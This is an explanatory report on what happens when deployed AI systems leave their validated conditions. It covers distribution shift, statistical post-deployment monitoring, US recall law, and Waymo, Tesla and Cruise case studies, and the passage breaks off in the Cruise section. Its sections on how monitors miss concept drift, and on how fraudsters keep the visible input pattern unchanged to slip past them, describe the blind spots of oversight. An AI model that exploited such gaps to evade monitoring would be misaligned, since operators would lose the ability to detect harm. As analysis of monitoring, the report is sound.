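# Recall or adaptation when a deployed AI system leaves its validated conditions

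## The choice: withdraw, restrict, roll back or adapt

The validated conditions of an AI system are the inputs, users, places and uses for which there is evidence that the system performs acceptably. A driving system may be validated for dry city streets, and a diagnostic model may be validated for adults photographed with one kind of camera. Once in use, the system tends to meet other conditions, and its maker, the organisation that operates it, or a regulator then has to decide what to do. They can take the system out of use, limit where it may run, return to an earlier version, or change it so that it works in the new conditions. Some systems can also change themselves while they run.

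Each option can do harm. Withdrawing a system ends whatever good it was doing, and an update can be worse than the fault it was meant to fix. The word "recall" also causes some confusion, because many people think of it as the opposite of a fix, although a recall under US law often involves fixing the product.

### What validation establishes

A validation result is a measurement taken under particular conditions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, give this a form that helps with everything that follows. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$ in the nominal conditions, where the developers know that the model $f$ works. Score each answer with a loss $\ell$ between 0 and 1. The model's risk is its expected loss,

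$$R_0 = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_0}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right],$$

and validation estimates $R_0$. The estimate puts no limit on the risk $R_t$ at a later time $t$, when the data come from some other distribution $P_t$. That later risk may be higher, or about the same, or even lower. So a system that leaves its validated conditions has lost its evidence, which is a different thing from having failed.

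Evidence that supports one claim about a model may not support another. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. A 2016 evaluation against ophthalmologists' gradings found the model highly accurate, and there is good reason to expect photographs to suffice because the disease leaves visible marks on the retina. This supports the claim that the model detects the disease in such photographs. The claim that it should guide referrals in a given clinic needs separate evidence, because it depends on that clinic's patients and image quality. The paper proposes that regulators permit reliance only within the scope of the evidence. Where the evidence fails, its remedies include narrowing the permitted use, obtaining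 more evidence or withdrawing the claim.

They also warn about a common shortcut in testing, in which developers split one dataset at random into a training part and a test part. If the data contain a quirk, such as a mark left by one hospital's scanner, both parts contain it, and a model that relies on the quirk passes the test.

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls for test sets that are "representative of conditions of expected use". Its companion playbook, as summarized by the privacy group EPIC, recommends logging the inputs whenever someone tries to use a system beyond its "well-defined range of system validity". Following this advice requires someone to have defined that range. Makers of automated driving systems define an operational design domain, which consists of the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions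 for which they designed the system. It is hard to see what the equivalent list would be for a general-purpose chatbot.

### How a system leaves its validated conditions

The world around a system can change after deployment. Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers validated a system and the data it now receives. Two kinds of shift call for different responses.

A hypothetical hospital model flags all patients over 70, and only patients over 70, as likely to develop a certain complication after surgery. In the validation data, 200 of every 1,000 patients are over 70, and 60% of them develop the complication, as do 5% of the other 800. The model therefore produces 80 false alarms and 40 misses, for a total of 120 errors per 1,000 patients.

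Now the hospital takes on a retirement district, and 500 of every 1,000 patients are over 70, but the rates within each age group stay the same. This is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between inputs and outcomes does not. Errors rise to 225 per 1,000 patients, but flagging the over-70s is still the best rule based on age alone, and retraining on the new patients would produce the same rule.

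Suppose instead that the ages stay the same and a new surgical technique cuts the over-70s' rate from 60% to 20%. This is concept drift, a change in the relation between age and outcome. Errors rise to 200, and the rule is now wrong, since flagging nobody would produce only 80. This case calls for a different model, even though errors rise less than they did when the ages changed.

Covariate shift can be more harmful than this. A complex model trained on too few patients of some kind may always have performed poorly on them, and the shift makes such patients more common. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, list changing demographics and new methods of data collection as typical clinical causes of covariate shift, and new guidelines and changed practice as typical causes of concept drift. They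 also include label shift, in which an outcome becomes more or less common, as flu does with the seasons. An event such as a pandemic can cause all three at once.

Users can also put an unchanged system to a new use. Mukundan and colleagues describe a hiring model that predicts how long employees will stay in a job. An employer reads a low score as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. The predictions may be as accurate as they were at validation, but nobody collected evidence that the score measures diligence.

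Rare events can cause failures even when neither the world nor the users have changed in any lasting way. The event was always possible, but the test contained too few examples of it. If a system passes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At a million uses a day, that would be 1,000 failures a day. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) argue that average performance is a weak guide where stakes are high, because unlikely situations can account for most of the losses.

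### Departures that a system can and cannot detect

Some departures are easy to detect because there is an explicit limit and a measurement to compare with it. A vehicle with a map of its operational design domain can check its position against the map. Without an explicit limit, an operator can statistically compare recent inputs with the validation inputs. In the hospital example, where the share of patients over 70 rises from 20% to 50%, a test would detect the change within a few dozen patients.

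Input tests can raise alarms over harmless shifts and miss concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) argues that missing this kind of drift is unavoidable. Any statistic that a monitor computes from the inputs is a function $T(X)$, so if the distribution of $X$ stays the same, the distribution of $T(X)$ does too, even if the outcomes change. In the paper's trials with pure concept drift, every signal changed by exactly zero. In the hospital example, the new surgical technique does not change the patients' ages. People can also exploit this gap deliberately. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes fraudsters who change their methods while keeping the visible pattern of transactions the same.

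Within that limit, methods for telling harmful shifts from harmless ones without outcome data have improved. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor for models that predict from tables of data. For each new batch of cases, the monitor briefly retrains the model's final layers to contradict the model's predictions on that batch while still getting a small set of familiar, labelled cases right. These two aims conflict on a familiar batch but hardly interfere on a strange one, so the retrained copy does better on the labelled cases when the batch is strange. An unusually low loss on those cases triggers the alarm. The rate of false alarms has a proven ceiling. The proof that the method detects harm is weaker. It covers only very large shifts, and its condition did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where it was estimated, though direct measurements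 supported the mechanism on nine of them. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) also guarantees detection, again under assumptions about the shift and the true labels. Both methods still compute a function of the inputs, so the argument about $T(X)$ applies to them.

Concept drift becomes detectable once someone collects outcomes. Zhang and colleagues track the running risk $\bar R_t$, the average of $R_1,\dots,R_t$, and want an alarm when

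$$\bar R_t > R_0 + \epsilon_{\text{tol}},$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the rise in risk that the operator will tolerate. Since nobody observes these risks directly, the alarm goes off when a lower confidence bound on $\bar R_t$ passes an upper bound on $R_0$ plus the tolerance. Their contribution is to get tighter bounds out of few true labels: a second model guesses labels for the unlabelled cases, and the true labels serve to correct the bias in its guesses.

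This rule takes time to detect a change even if the operator knows every daily risk exactly. Suppose the risk is 0.05 for 90 days and then jumps to 0.25, and the rule tolerates a rise of 0.05 above the initial risk. The average since launch does not cross 0.10 until 30 days after the jump. A shorter averaging window would react sooner but raise more false alarms. Outcomes may also arrive late. For example, nobody can score a prediction of readmission within 30 days until the 30 days are up. Dolin and colleagues note that true labels after deployment are often delayed, costly or unavailable, and that average figures can hide a decline in one group of patients. They cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

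None of these monitors would catch the problem in the hiring example. The employer can collect outcomes for years and find that the model still predicts retention as well as ever. Someone has to look at the decisions people make with the score to discover that it now stands in for diligence.

### The responses

The possible responses range from taking a system out of use to letting it modify itself. They differ in whether the system keeps running, who changes it, and who approves the change.

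| Response | Does the system keep running? | Who changes it? | Who approves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | No, for a time or for good | Nobody | Maker, operator or regulator |
| Fallback | Not in the situation at hand: a simpler system, a safe state or a human takes over | Nobody | The designers, beforehand |
| Restriction | Yes, in fewer conditions | Nobody; only the permission changes | Maker or operator; a regulator can impose it |
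| Rollback | Yes, as an earlier version | Usually the maker | Usually the maker |
| Adaptation by people | Yes, or again after a pause | Maker or operator | The maker alone, or a regulator |
| Learning in operation | Yes | The system itself | Whoever approved the learning procedure |

Restriction limits the system to the conditions its validation evidence covers. It works if those conditions can be clearly defined and the system or its operator can tell when they are met, so it suits a change like a road closure better than a change in a disease.

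Rollback restores a version that once passed its tests, so it works well when a new release is faulty. If the world has changed, though, the older version was also tested under the old conditions, and restoring it may not help. In the hospital example, every earlier version of the rule predates the new technique.

Adapting a system requires new evidence. A regulator can examine each new version, or approve a list of future changes along with the tests each must pass, as the FDA does with predetermined change control plans for medical devices. A system that learns in operation changes its own parameters without a separate release, so whoever approves it has to judge the learning procedure before anyone knows what it will produce.

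A system that can adapt still needs close monitoring. Nguyen and colleagues examined a variant of one of their models built to withstand drift. Across 14 datasets, it did not close the gap in accuracy, and it made results measurably worse on three. Every shift that had been harmful remained harmful. They conclude that a detector should run before the adapter, partly to catch cases where the adapter causes the problem.

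### Why a recall can be an update

In US law, recall is a procedure for dealing with a defective product, and it leaves most of these options open. Title 49 of the U.S. Code sets the rules for vehicles. A maker that learns of a defect, and decides in good faith that it relates to safety, must notify the Secretary of Transportation as well as owners, purchasers and dealers. The Secretary can also find a defect after hearing the maker's side, and must then order the maker to give notice and provide a remedy. The remedy is free, and the maker may choose to repair the vehicle, replace it, or refund the price less depreciation. If a repair is not adequate within a reasonable time, the maker must replace the vehicle or give the refund.

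The same provisions require limited forms of withdrawal. A dealer may not deliver a new vehicle under an open recall until it is remedied. A rental company must stop renting affected cars as soon as practicable, and no later than 24 hours after the notice, or 48 hours if the notice covers more than 5,000 cars in its fleet. It may resume renting them before the final remedy exists if the notice specifies a temporary alteration that removes the risk and the company has made that alteration. A private owner gets a letter and is entitled to a repair, but these provisions do not require the owner to stop driving.

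The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which applies the law, treats software and software updates as motor vehicle equipment in an enforcement bulletin (NHTSA, 2016). Two of the bulletin's points apply directly to systems outside their validated conditions. Failures from reasonably foreseeable misuse can count as a defect, so a maker cannot dismiss every new use as the user's fault. And when engineers know the cause of a software hazard, there is a defect even if no failure has yet occurred, which matters for rare events.

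A manufacturer must still follow the recall procedure when it sends the fix over the air. In a letter to Tesla quoted by InsideEVs, NHTSA wrote that a manufacturer whose update mitigates an unreasonable safety risk must file a recall notice. According to Bloomberg Law, it must also notify owners by post, even if their cars already have the update, and report on the progress of the remedy. In December 2023, Tesla recalled its Autosteer driver-assistance feature and used an over-the-air update as the remedy. *Tesla OTA software update gets blown way out of proportion* (2023) called the word "recall" highly misleading. That criticism is fair in that no car has to be returned, but a recall carries duties that an ordinary update lacks and creates a public record of the defect. The robotaxi company Waymo has also carried out recalls by changing software.

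Medical products follow the same pattern. Section 7.3 of Title 21 of the US federal regulations defines a recall as a firm's "removal or correction of a marketed product" that the FDA considers unlawful and would take legal action against. Correction includes repairing, modifying, adjusting, relabelling or inspecting a product without moving it elsewhere. A firm that changes the software of a device on a hospital's premises can therefore be conducting a recall. The FDA grades the hazard from class I (a reasonable probability of serious harm or death) to class III (harm unlikely). The same rules define a "market withdrawal" as a removal or correction that involves a minor violation or none. This report uses "withdrawal" in its plain sense of taking a system out of use. EU law has its own definitions.

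Neither body of law, then, makes anyone choose between recalling a system and adapting it. What remains is a practical choice about harm.

### A worked comparison

The figures in this example are invented. A system has left its validated conditions and now causes 10 units of harm a day. The operator looks 10 days ahead. Withdrawal would cause 4 units of harm a day through lost service, plus 5 units once from the disruption of stopping. An available update has a 0.8 chance of cutting the harm to 2 units a day and a 0.2 chance of raising it to 30.

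| Choice | Calculation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Run unchanged | 10 × 10 | 100 |
| Withdraw | 10 × 4 + 5 | 45 |
| Update and leave it | 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 300 | 76 |
| Update; if it is bad, withdraw after one day | 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (30 + 9 × 4 + 5) | 30.2 |

The update is the same in the last two rows, but it goes from much worse than withdrawal to much better because of the operator's ability to notice a bad result and undo it. If noticing takes $d$ days, the expected harm is $25 + 5.2d$. This is 40.6 at three days, still better than withdrawing at once, and 45.8 at four days, slightly worse. On these figures, an operator whose outcome data arrive after a week should withdraw, even though the update will probably work.

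Monitoring also lowers how reliable an update has to be. An operator who cannot detect a bad update should choose updating over withdrawal only if the chance that the update is bad is below about 9%. If the operator can detect a bad update after one day, the threshold rises to 49%. However, monitors can also raise false alarms, and one that shuts down a good update after a day increases the loss from 20 to 43.

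Reversibility is worth most when the operator has something acceptable to return to. Suppose that after one bad day the operator rolls back to the old version instead of withdrawing the system. The old version still does 10 units of harm a day in the new conditions, so the expected total rises from 30.2 to 40.

An operator can also withdraw the system first and adapt it afterwards. If the operator stops the system at once, spends two days on a test that reliably distinguishes a good update from a bad one, and redeploys only a good one, the expected harm is 32.2. That is nearly as low as the best row, and no one is exposed to the version that does 30 units of harm a day. However, the test may not be reliable, because a test bench may reproduce the old conditions better than the new ones.

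A longer horizon favours the update. Over 100 days, withdrawal costs 405, while updating with detection after one day costs 246.2. This advantage doesn't apply if conditions are about to return to normal.

Minimising the average loss can also be the wrong goal. The option with the lowest average carries a one-in-five chance of losing 71 units, while withdrawal loses 45 for certain. Where the bad outcome is deaths on a road, an operator or regulator may reasonably accept a higher average loss to avoid the risk of the worst one.

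In practice most of these inputs are unknown. Estimating the present rate of harm requires outcome data that may not exist yet. The harm from losing the service depends on what people use instead, and it often falls on different people from those a faulty system would hurt, so adding the two harms in one unit involves a moral judgement. Operators rarely have a track record for estimating the chance that an update is bad, and the size of the worst case is hard to estimate because such events are rare. Operators do have some control over the delay before anyone notices a problem and over the plan for what happens next. Dai and colleagues would let an autonomous system do more only when each safety property has a measurable signal, an action fixed beforehand and a named person to whom problems are referred. Current practice seems to fall short of that. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed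 AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops that NIST held with federal agencies and outside experts. One participant said it was unclear what the plan is once a monitor finds an anomaly, and another asked whether there is any way to backtrack if harm arises.

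## Robotaxis on closed freeways: restriction, software remedy and recurrence

Waymo, a sister company of Google, began carrying passengers on freeways in its driverless taxis in late 2025. In April and May 2026, some of the cars drove into freeway lanes closed for roadworks. Waymo took the fleet off freeways, changed the software and then returned the cars to freeways. In the autumn, the cars entered closed lanes again, eleven times in six weeks, and California barred them from its freeways.

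Roadworks are unavoidable for a freeway service but hard to validate against, because each site has its own layout and may be gone the next morning. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) explains that the cars rely on detailed maps made beforehand, and a sudden change to the road can make the map conflict with what the sensors detect.

### The spring closures and the June recall

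Waymo's own defect report, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives the fullest account of the spring incidents. On April 11 a Waymo car in Phoenix failed to recognise a ramp closure sign and drove past it into a pre-planned construction zone. Five more such incidents occurred on April 19. The next day Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee began a series of meetings about them. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had made operational changes, including better awareness of closures.

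On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into active construction lanes. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade describes a May trip in which the car sped up through a construction zone while police chased it. The committee restricted freeway driving again on May 19, this time until Waymo had found and dealt with the root causes.

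Waymo said the Bay Area entries may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding some other freeway hazard, or both. A better list of planned closures could have kept cars out of the Phoenix sites, but it would not stop a car from prioritising the wrong hazard once it reaches the cones. The April changes may therefore have worked as intended without fixing the May problem.

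News reports usually count the May pause as the first of the year. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), for instance, calls the November pause the second since the service began. Waymo's report also lists restrictions in April, without giving their extent. If those are counted, Waymo had already restricted freeway driving once, eased the restriction and seen its cars enter closed lanes again before it wrote the software remedy.

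Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the problem on June 1, asked for more information, and decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles, all with the company's fifth-generation driving system. Waymo began installing the new software on June 16, and by June 29 every car capable of driverless operation had it. The update improved the recognition of freeway construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote staff could help more if a car entered a closure.

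Sources give different dates for Waymo's return to freeways. Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on June 25, four days before the last cars received the update. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return on July 29, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) says it started in Phoenix that day. Both dates could be right if Waymo drove without paying passengers at first, but that is a guess.

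### Eleven more entries

Waymo's next freeway recall, number 26E086, followed in November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them.

Two events in that period became public immediately. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, highway patrol officers were holding traffic back to clear debris on Interstate 280 when a Waymo car tried to get past them, and they had to block it with their cruisers. The Burlingame entries are probably among the eight and separate from the three on November 9.

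On November 6, Waymo also narrowed the conditions in which its cars could operate, to reduce their exposure to freeway closures. Infobae points out that the last three entries came only three days later. A restriction of this kind could fail because a car needs either a complete and current list of closures or the ability to recognise a closure on arrival, and Waymo's cars were already in doubt on the second. The restriction may still have prevented other entries, but there is no way to count them.

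The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's driverless car permits, barred Waymo from freeways on November 11. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service in its other markets too. On November 19 it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes, and its interim remedy is to keep the cars off all freeways. As of November 30, Waymo had no final remedy.

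The other recall concerned officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions and the officer was then temporarily hidden from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo finished installing the fix for this problem on November 6, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes a Waymo spokesperson describing both recalls as "standard steps".

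### California's order

The DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, said this was because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones where workers, vehicles and equipment were present, and similar incidents had occurred on May 18 (The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the DMV also concluded that earlier corrective measures had not fixed the problem.

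Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and called them "largely isolated incidents". It also points to its general record, which by its own figures includes 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. That record is relevant to the harm a ban could do, since some passengers will presumably go by human-driven car instead. But it is very little evidence of safety at closures, because a car could be far safer than a person on nearly every mile and still endanger a road crew.

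The order bars passenger service and testing without a human driver on California freeways. Waymo's cars still run on surface streets, and Potter reports that the company continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The restriction lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken "effective corrective actions" to address the deficiencies that led to the order.

The DMV only recently gained the power to impose this kind of partial ban. In 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, outright. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules, adopted on April 28, that let it impose narrower limits on a fleet's size, location, speed and weather conditions. The legal text, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*,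 allows these measures when a full suspension is not required. The DMV can remove a type of road from the operational design domain, cut the hours of operation, or require a person in the vehicle.

The DMV must normally give 30 days' written notice before it restricts a permit, but it can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must provide within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV must lift it once the company has submitted data describing how it has addressed the deficiencies and the DMV is satisfied.

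The rules set no minimum amount of driving for a company returning to a road after repeated failures. By contrast, a company that wants to add a new type of road to its permit must generally test for at least 25,000 autonomous miles in the intended conditions and submit an updated safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. A returning company could in principle face a lighter formal requirement than one that has never driven there, although the DMV can ask for more.

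Another provision lets the DMV immediately suspend a permit for vehicles under an open NHTSA recall of their driving system. Waymo's closed-lane recall covers every car and still lacks a final remedy, so the DMV could apparently use this provision against the whole fleet. It has taken no action against the surface-street service. The provision lets the DMV act quickly once a company admits a defect, but it could also lead companies to delay admitting defects.

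### How many clean encounters would be enough

Waymo now has to show that a new remedy works, and a simple piece of statistics indicates how much driving that could take. Let $p$ be the chance that a car enters a closed lane when it meets a closure, and assume that encounters are independent. The chance of $n$ encounters without an entry is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on $p$:

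$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the true failure rate were higher than $3/n$, $n$ encounters without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this bound the rule of three, and the 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$.

The same reasoning applies to Waymo's point that nobody was hurt. The approximation is rough for only eleven entries, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 24%, so the collision-free autumn record is compatible with a collision in almost one of every four entries. The true chance may well be far lower, but eleven entries are too few to show that.

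In this table, the number of clean encounters needed rises in proportion to the strength of the claim. The daily rates are invented. Ten closures a day might represent a small test fleet with human drivers, and 100 a large commercial one.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean encounters needed | Time at 10 a day | Time at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 entry per 100 closures | 300 | 30 days | 3 days |
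| At most 1 per 1,000 | 3,000 | 300 days | 30 days |
| At most 1 per 10,000 | 30,000 | about 8 years | 300 days |

A fleet that meets 100 closures a day and enters one in 1,000 would still enter one every ten days on average. If a vehicle enters one closure during the test, supporting the claim of at most 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 encounters instead of 3,000.

When nobody has counted the encounters, the rule can be applied to time instead, provided that exposure stays constant. To claim fewer than one entry a month, a fleet needs three months without any. Waymo's summer shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose that the cars returned on June 25 and entered no closed lanes before October 1. Those 98 days without an entry would support a claim of at most one entry every 33 days. At that rate, about one entry would be expected between October 1 and November 6, but there were eight. If the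 cars returned only on July 29, the period without an entry falls to 64 days and the expected number rises to 1.7. With either return date, the probability of eight or more entries at a constant rate within the bound is less than one in a thousand.

Exposure to freeway roadworks probably varied. A gradual return would have put few cars on freeways at first, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo expanded its California service area in August. Roadworks may also have increased or changed in kind in the autumn. A clean record from a small fleet in one city is weak evidence of how a larger fleet would perform in five cities.

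The entries also cluster, with the thirteen in spring falling on only three days, which had one, five and seven. Cars with the same software that pass the same cones are likely to make the same mistake, so a hundred passes through one site are closer to one test than to a hundred. If 3,000 clean passes covered only 300 different closures, the cautious calculation uses 300, and the bound weakens from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

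A new software release creates a further difficulty, because the clean encounters belong to the version that drove them. Suppose the old version had $n_1$ clean encounters and the new one has had $n_2$. If the update made the failure rate at most $k$ times as high as before, the upper bound for the new version is

$$\frac{3}{n_2 + n_1/k}.$$

With 30,000 clean encounters on the old version and 300 on the new, a harmless update ($k=1$) leaves the bound at about 1 in 10,000. If the update could have made things ten times worse, the bound is 1 in 1,100. If it could have made them worse by any amount, only the 300 new encounters count and the bound is 1 in 100. A developer can recover part of the lost evidence by replaying recorded closures through the new software, and the DMV accepts simulation data in an updated safety case. But a replay tests only closures that some car has already met, and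 a simulation's reliability depends on how accurately it models the road.

### School buses: a defect that arrived with an update

Waymo's earlier recall over school buses shows that $k$ can be large. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars had long had features to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that these features caused no trouble around school buses until the August 20, 2025 release changed how the software predicted what others on the road would do. After that, the software could treat a car waiting behind a stopped school bus as being in the bus's way and make it drive on. Clean encounters before the release, however many, would have given little warning of this.

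Waymo identified the first such event, on September 22, through its own monitoring. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, outside its usual release schedule. The cars stayed in service throughout. The fault is linked to twelve citations and no collisions. Waymo's report lists only the repair, although rollback seems suited to a fault that came with a new release. The company may have had good reasons not to roll back, since an older version would also have restored whatever faults the August release had fixed.

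BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least five illegal passes after Waymo had told it that the problem was fixed. Some of these might have involved cars still waiting for the update, since installation took 12 days, but that delay cannot explain the violations over the following year. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, its procedure for checking whether a recall remedy was adequate. According to The Straits Times, most of the violations at issue happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

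This does not prove that the update failed to do what Waymo designed it to do. The company fixed one cause of cars passing stopped buses, but there may be others, such as failing to detect the stop arm. A child in the road is in danger either way. Similarly, the June freeway software may have corrected the priorities that caused the cars' errors in May, and the autumn entries may have had another cause. A remedy for a known mechanism is therefore best judged by how often the dangerous event still happens, whatever the cause.

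### Flooded roads: restriction as a remedy

Waymo restricted when and where its cars could drive because of flood risk before it decided to recall their software. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that it further restricted the fleet's operation the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars from driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, it decided to recall the software on 3,791 vehicles.

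The restriction can work even if the car misjudges the water. Heavy rain usually comes with some warning, and the locations of low-lying roads are fixed, so Waymo could draw the boundary well outside the danger. That is an advantage over the November 6 attempt to avoid freeway closures. But the restriction means losing service on many wet days when no road floods, and it offers little protection against flooding that no forecast predicts, such as from a burst main. It also works only if the boundary is wide enough. Waymo described the new limits as "additional", so the earlier ones seem to have let the car onto that road.

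Waymo called the restriction an interim remedy and said it was developing a final one. NHTSA also treated it as interim, noting that Waymo had not yet described the recall remedy and requiring an amended report. A company can therefore reduce the danger within hours by restricting its system while its recall remains unfinished. Waymo's restriction for closed freeways works because it is crude, and the company is now in a similar position there.

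### Tesla: alerts instead of limits

Tesla's recall of December 2023 covered about two million cars with Autosteer, the part of Tesla's Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. Autosteer is a Level 2 system in the usual classification, which means that, unlike a robotaxi, it needs a human driver to supervise it all the time. Tesla states in its instructions that Autosteer is meant for controlled-access highways, where there is no cross traffic, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere.

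The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, had objected to this for years. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The NTSB recommended in 2017 that makers of Level 2 systems restrict them to the conditions they were designed for. In 2019 another driver died in a very similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida, also on a road with cross traffic. The NTSB listed Tesla's failure to limit the system among the contributing causes of that crash. The agency argues that people supervise automation poorly once it seems to work, so the maker should not rely on them to keep the system on suitable roads.

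Tesla replied to the NTSB that limits based on an operational design domain do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. This argument has some merit, since a driver can see fog or a fallen branch that no map shows, and remains responsible for the car. Tesla also argued in a public statement in December 2023 that withholding such systems would be morally indefensible, because it believes they save lives. Limiting Autopilot to controlled-access highways would not have prevented every fatal crash, as a driver who died in Mountain View, California, in 2018 was using it on that type of highway.

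Tesla's reply is weak because it assumes an attentive driver. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it had found 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla on Autopilot hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. It also found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. California's rules for driverless cars take the opposite approach, requiring manufacturers to certify that their vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside their operational design domain.

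Tesla's recall remedy still let drivers choose which roads to use Autosteer on. Tesla made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and introduced suspensions for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It agreed to the recall without accepting NHTSA's analysis. Ownership may explain part of the difference from Waymo's flood remedy. Waymo owns all its cars and loses only its own revenue when it restricts them, while Tesla would have had to take a feature away from customers on roads where they were used to it.

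NHTSA opened a recall query into the remedy in April 2024, the same day it closed the investigation. It cited crashes in cars that already had the update and its own preliminary tests. It was also concerned that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and that a driver could easily reverse it. By May 2024 the agency had identified 20 crashes in updated cars. It had published no conclusion by the end of 2025.

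## When stopping causes harm: Cruise in 2023 and the San Francisco blackout of 2025

A restriction limits where a robotaxi may go, but the car also needs a fallback for when it is already in traffic and cannot continue. It has no driver to take over, so it is usually designed to reach a minimal risk condition. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines this in its J3016 document as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense, and that SAE places safety outside the document's scope. A car can therefore meet the definition while stopped in a dangerous place.

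### How a car decides to stop

Cars from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, monitored their own hardware and software and ranked any fault by how much driving ability remained. The ranking appears in an engineering analysis that Cruise (2024) released with its lawyers' report on the crash described below.

| Degraded state | What the car has lost | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing that affects driving | Finishes its shift |
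| 2 | Part of a safety system, but it can still drive | Finishes the trip, under tighter limits if needed, and returns for repair |
| 3 | Enough to put its driving or its fallback at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Part of its main driving system | Slows gradually on the backup system, steering clear of places like intersections |
| 5 | All of its main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

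The more a car has lost, the less choice it has about where to stop, so the worst faults leave it standing in traffic.

The software followed a separate procedure after a collision. It estimated how severe the collision was, partly from the kind of object involved and which side of the car it hit. It then chose between staying put and pulling over into the outermost lane, which would clear the road for other traffic.

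### The crash of October 2, 2023

Most of the public detail about the crash comes from people Cruise paid. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, working for Cruise and General Motors, investigated the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's behaviour from data that Cruise supplied. The public version of Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted. The legal scholar Smith (2024) notes that the lawyers wrote nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports give the most favourable picture possible.

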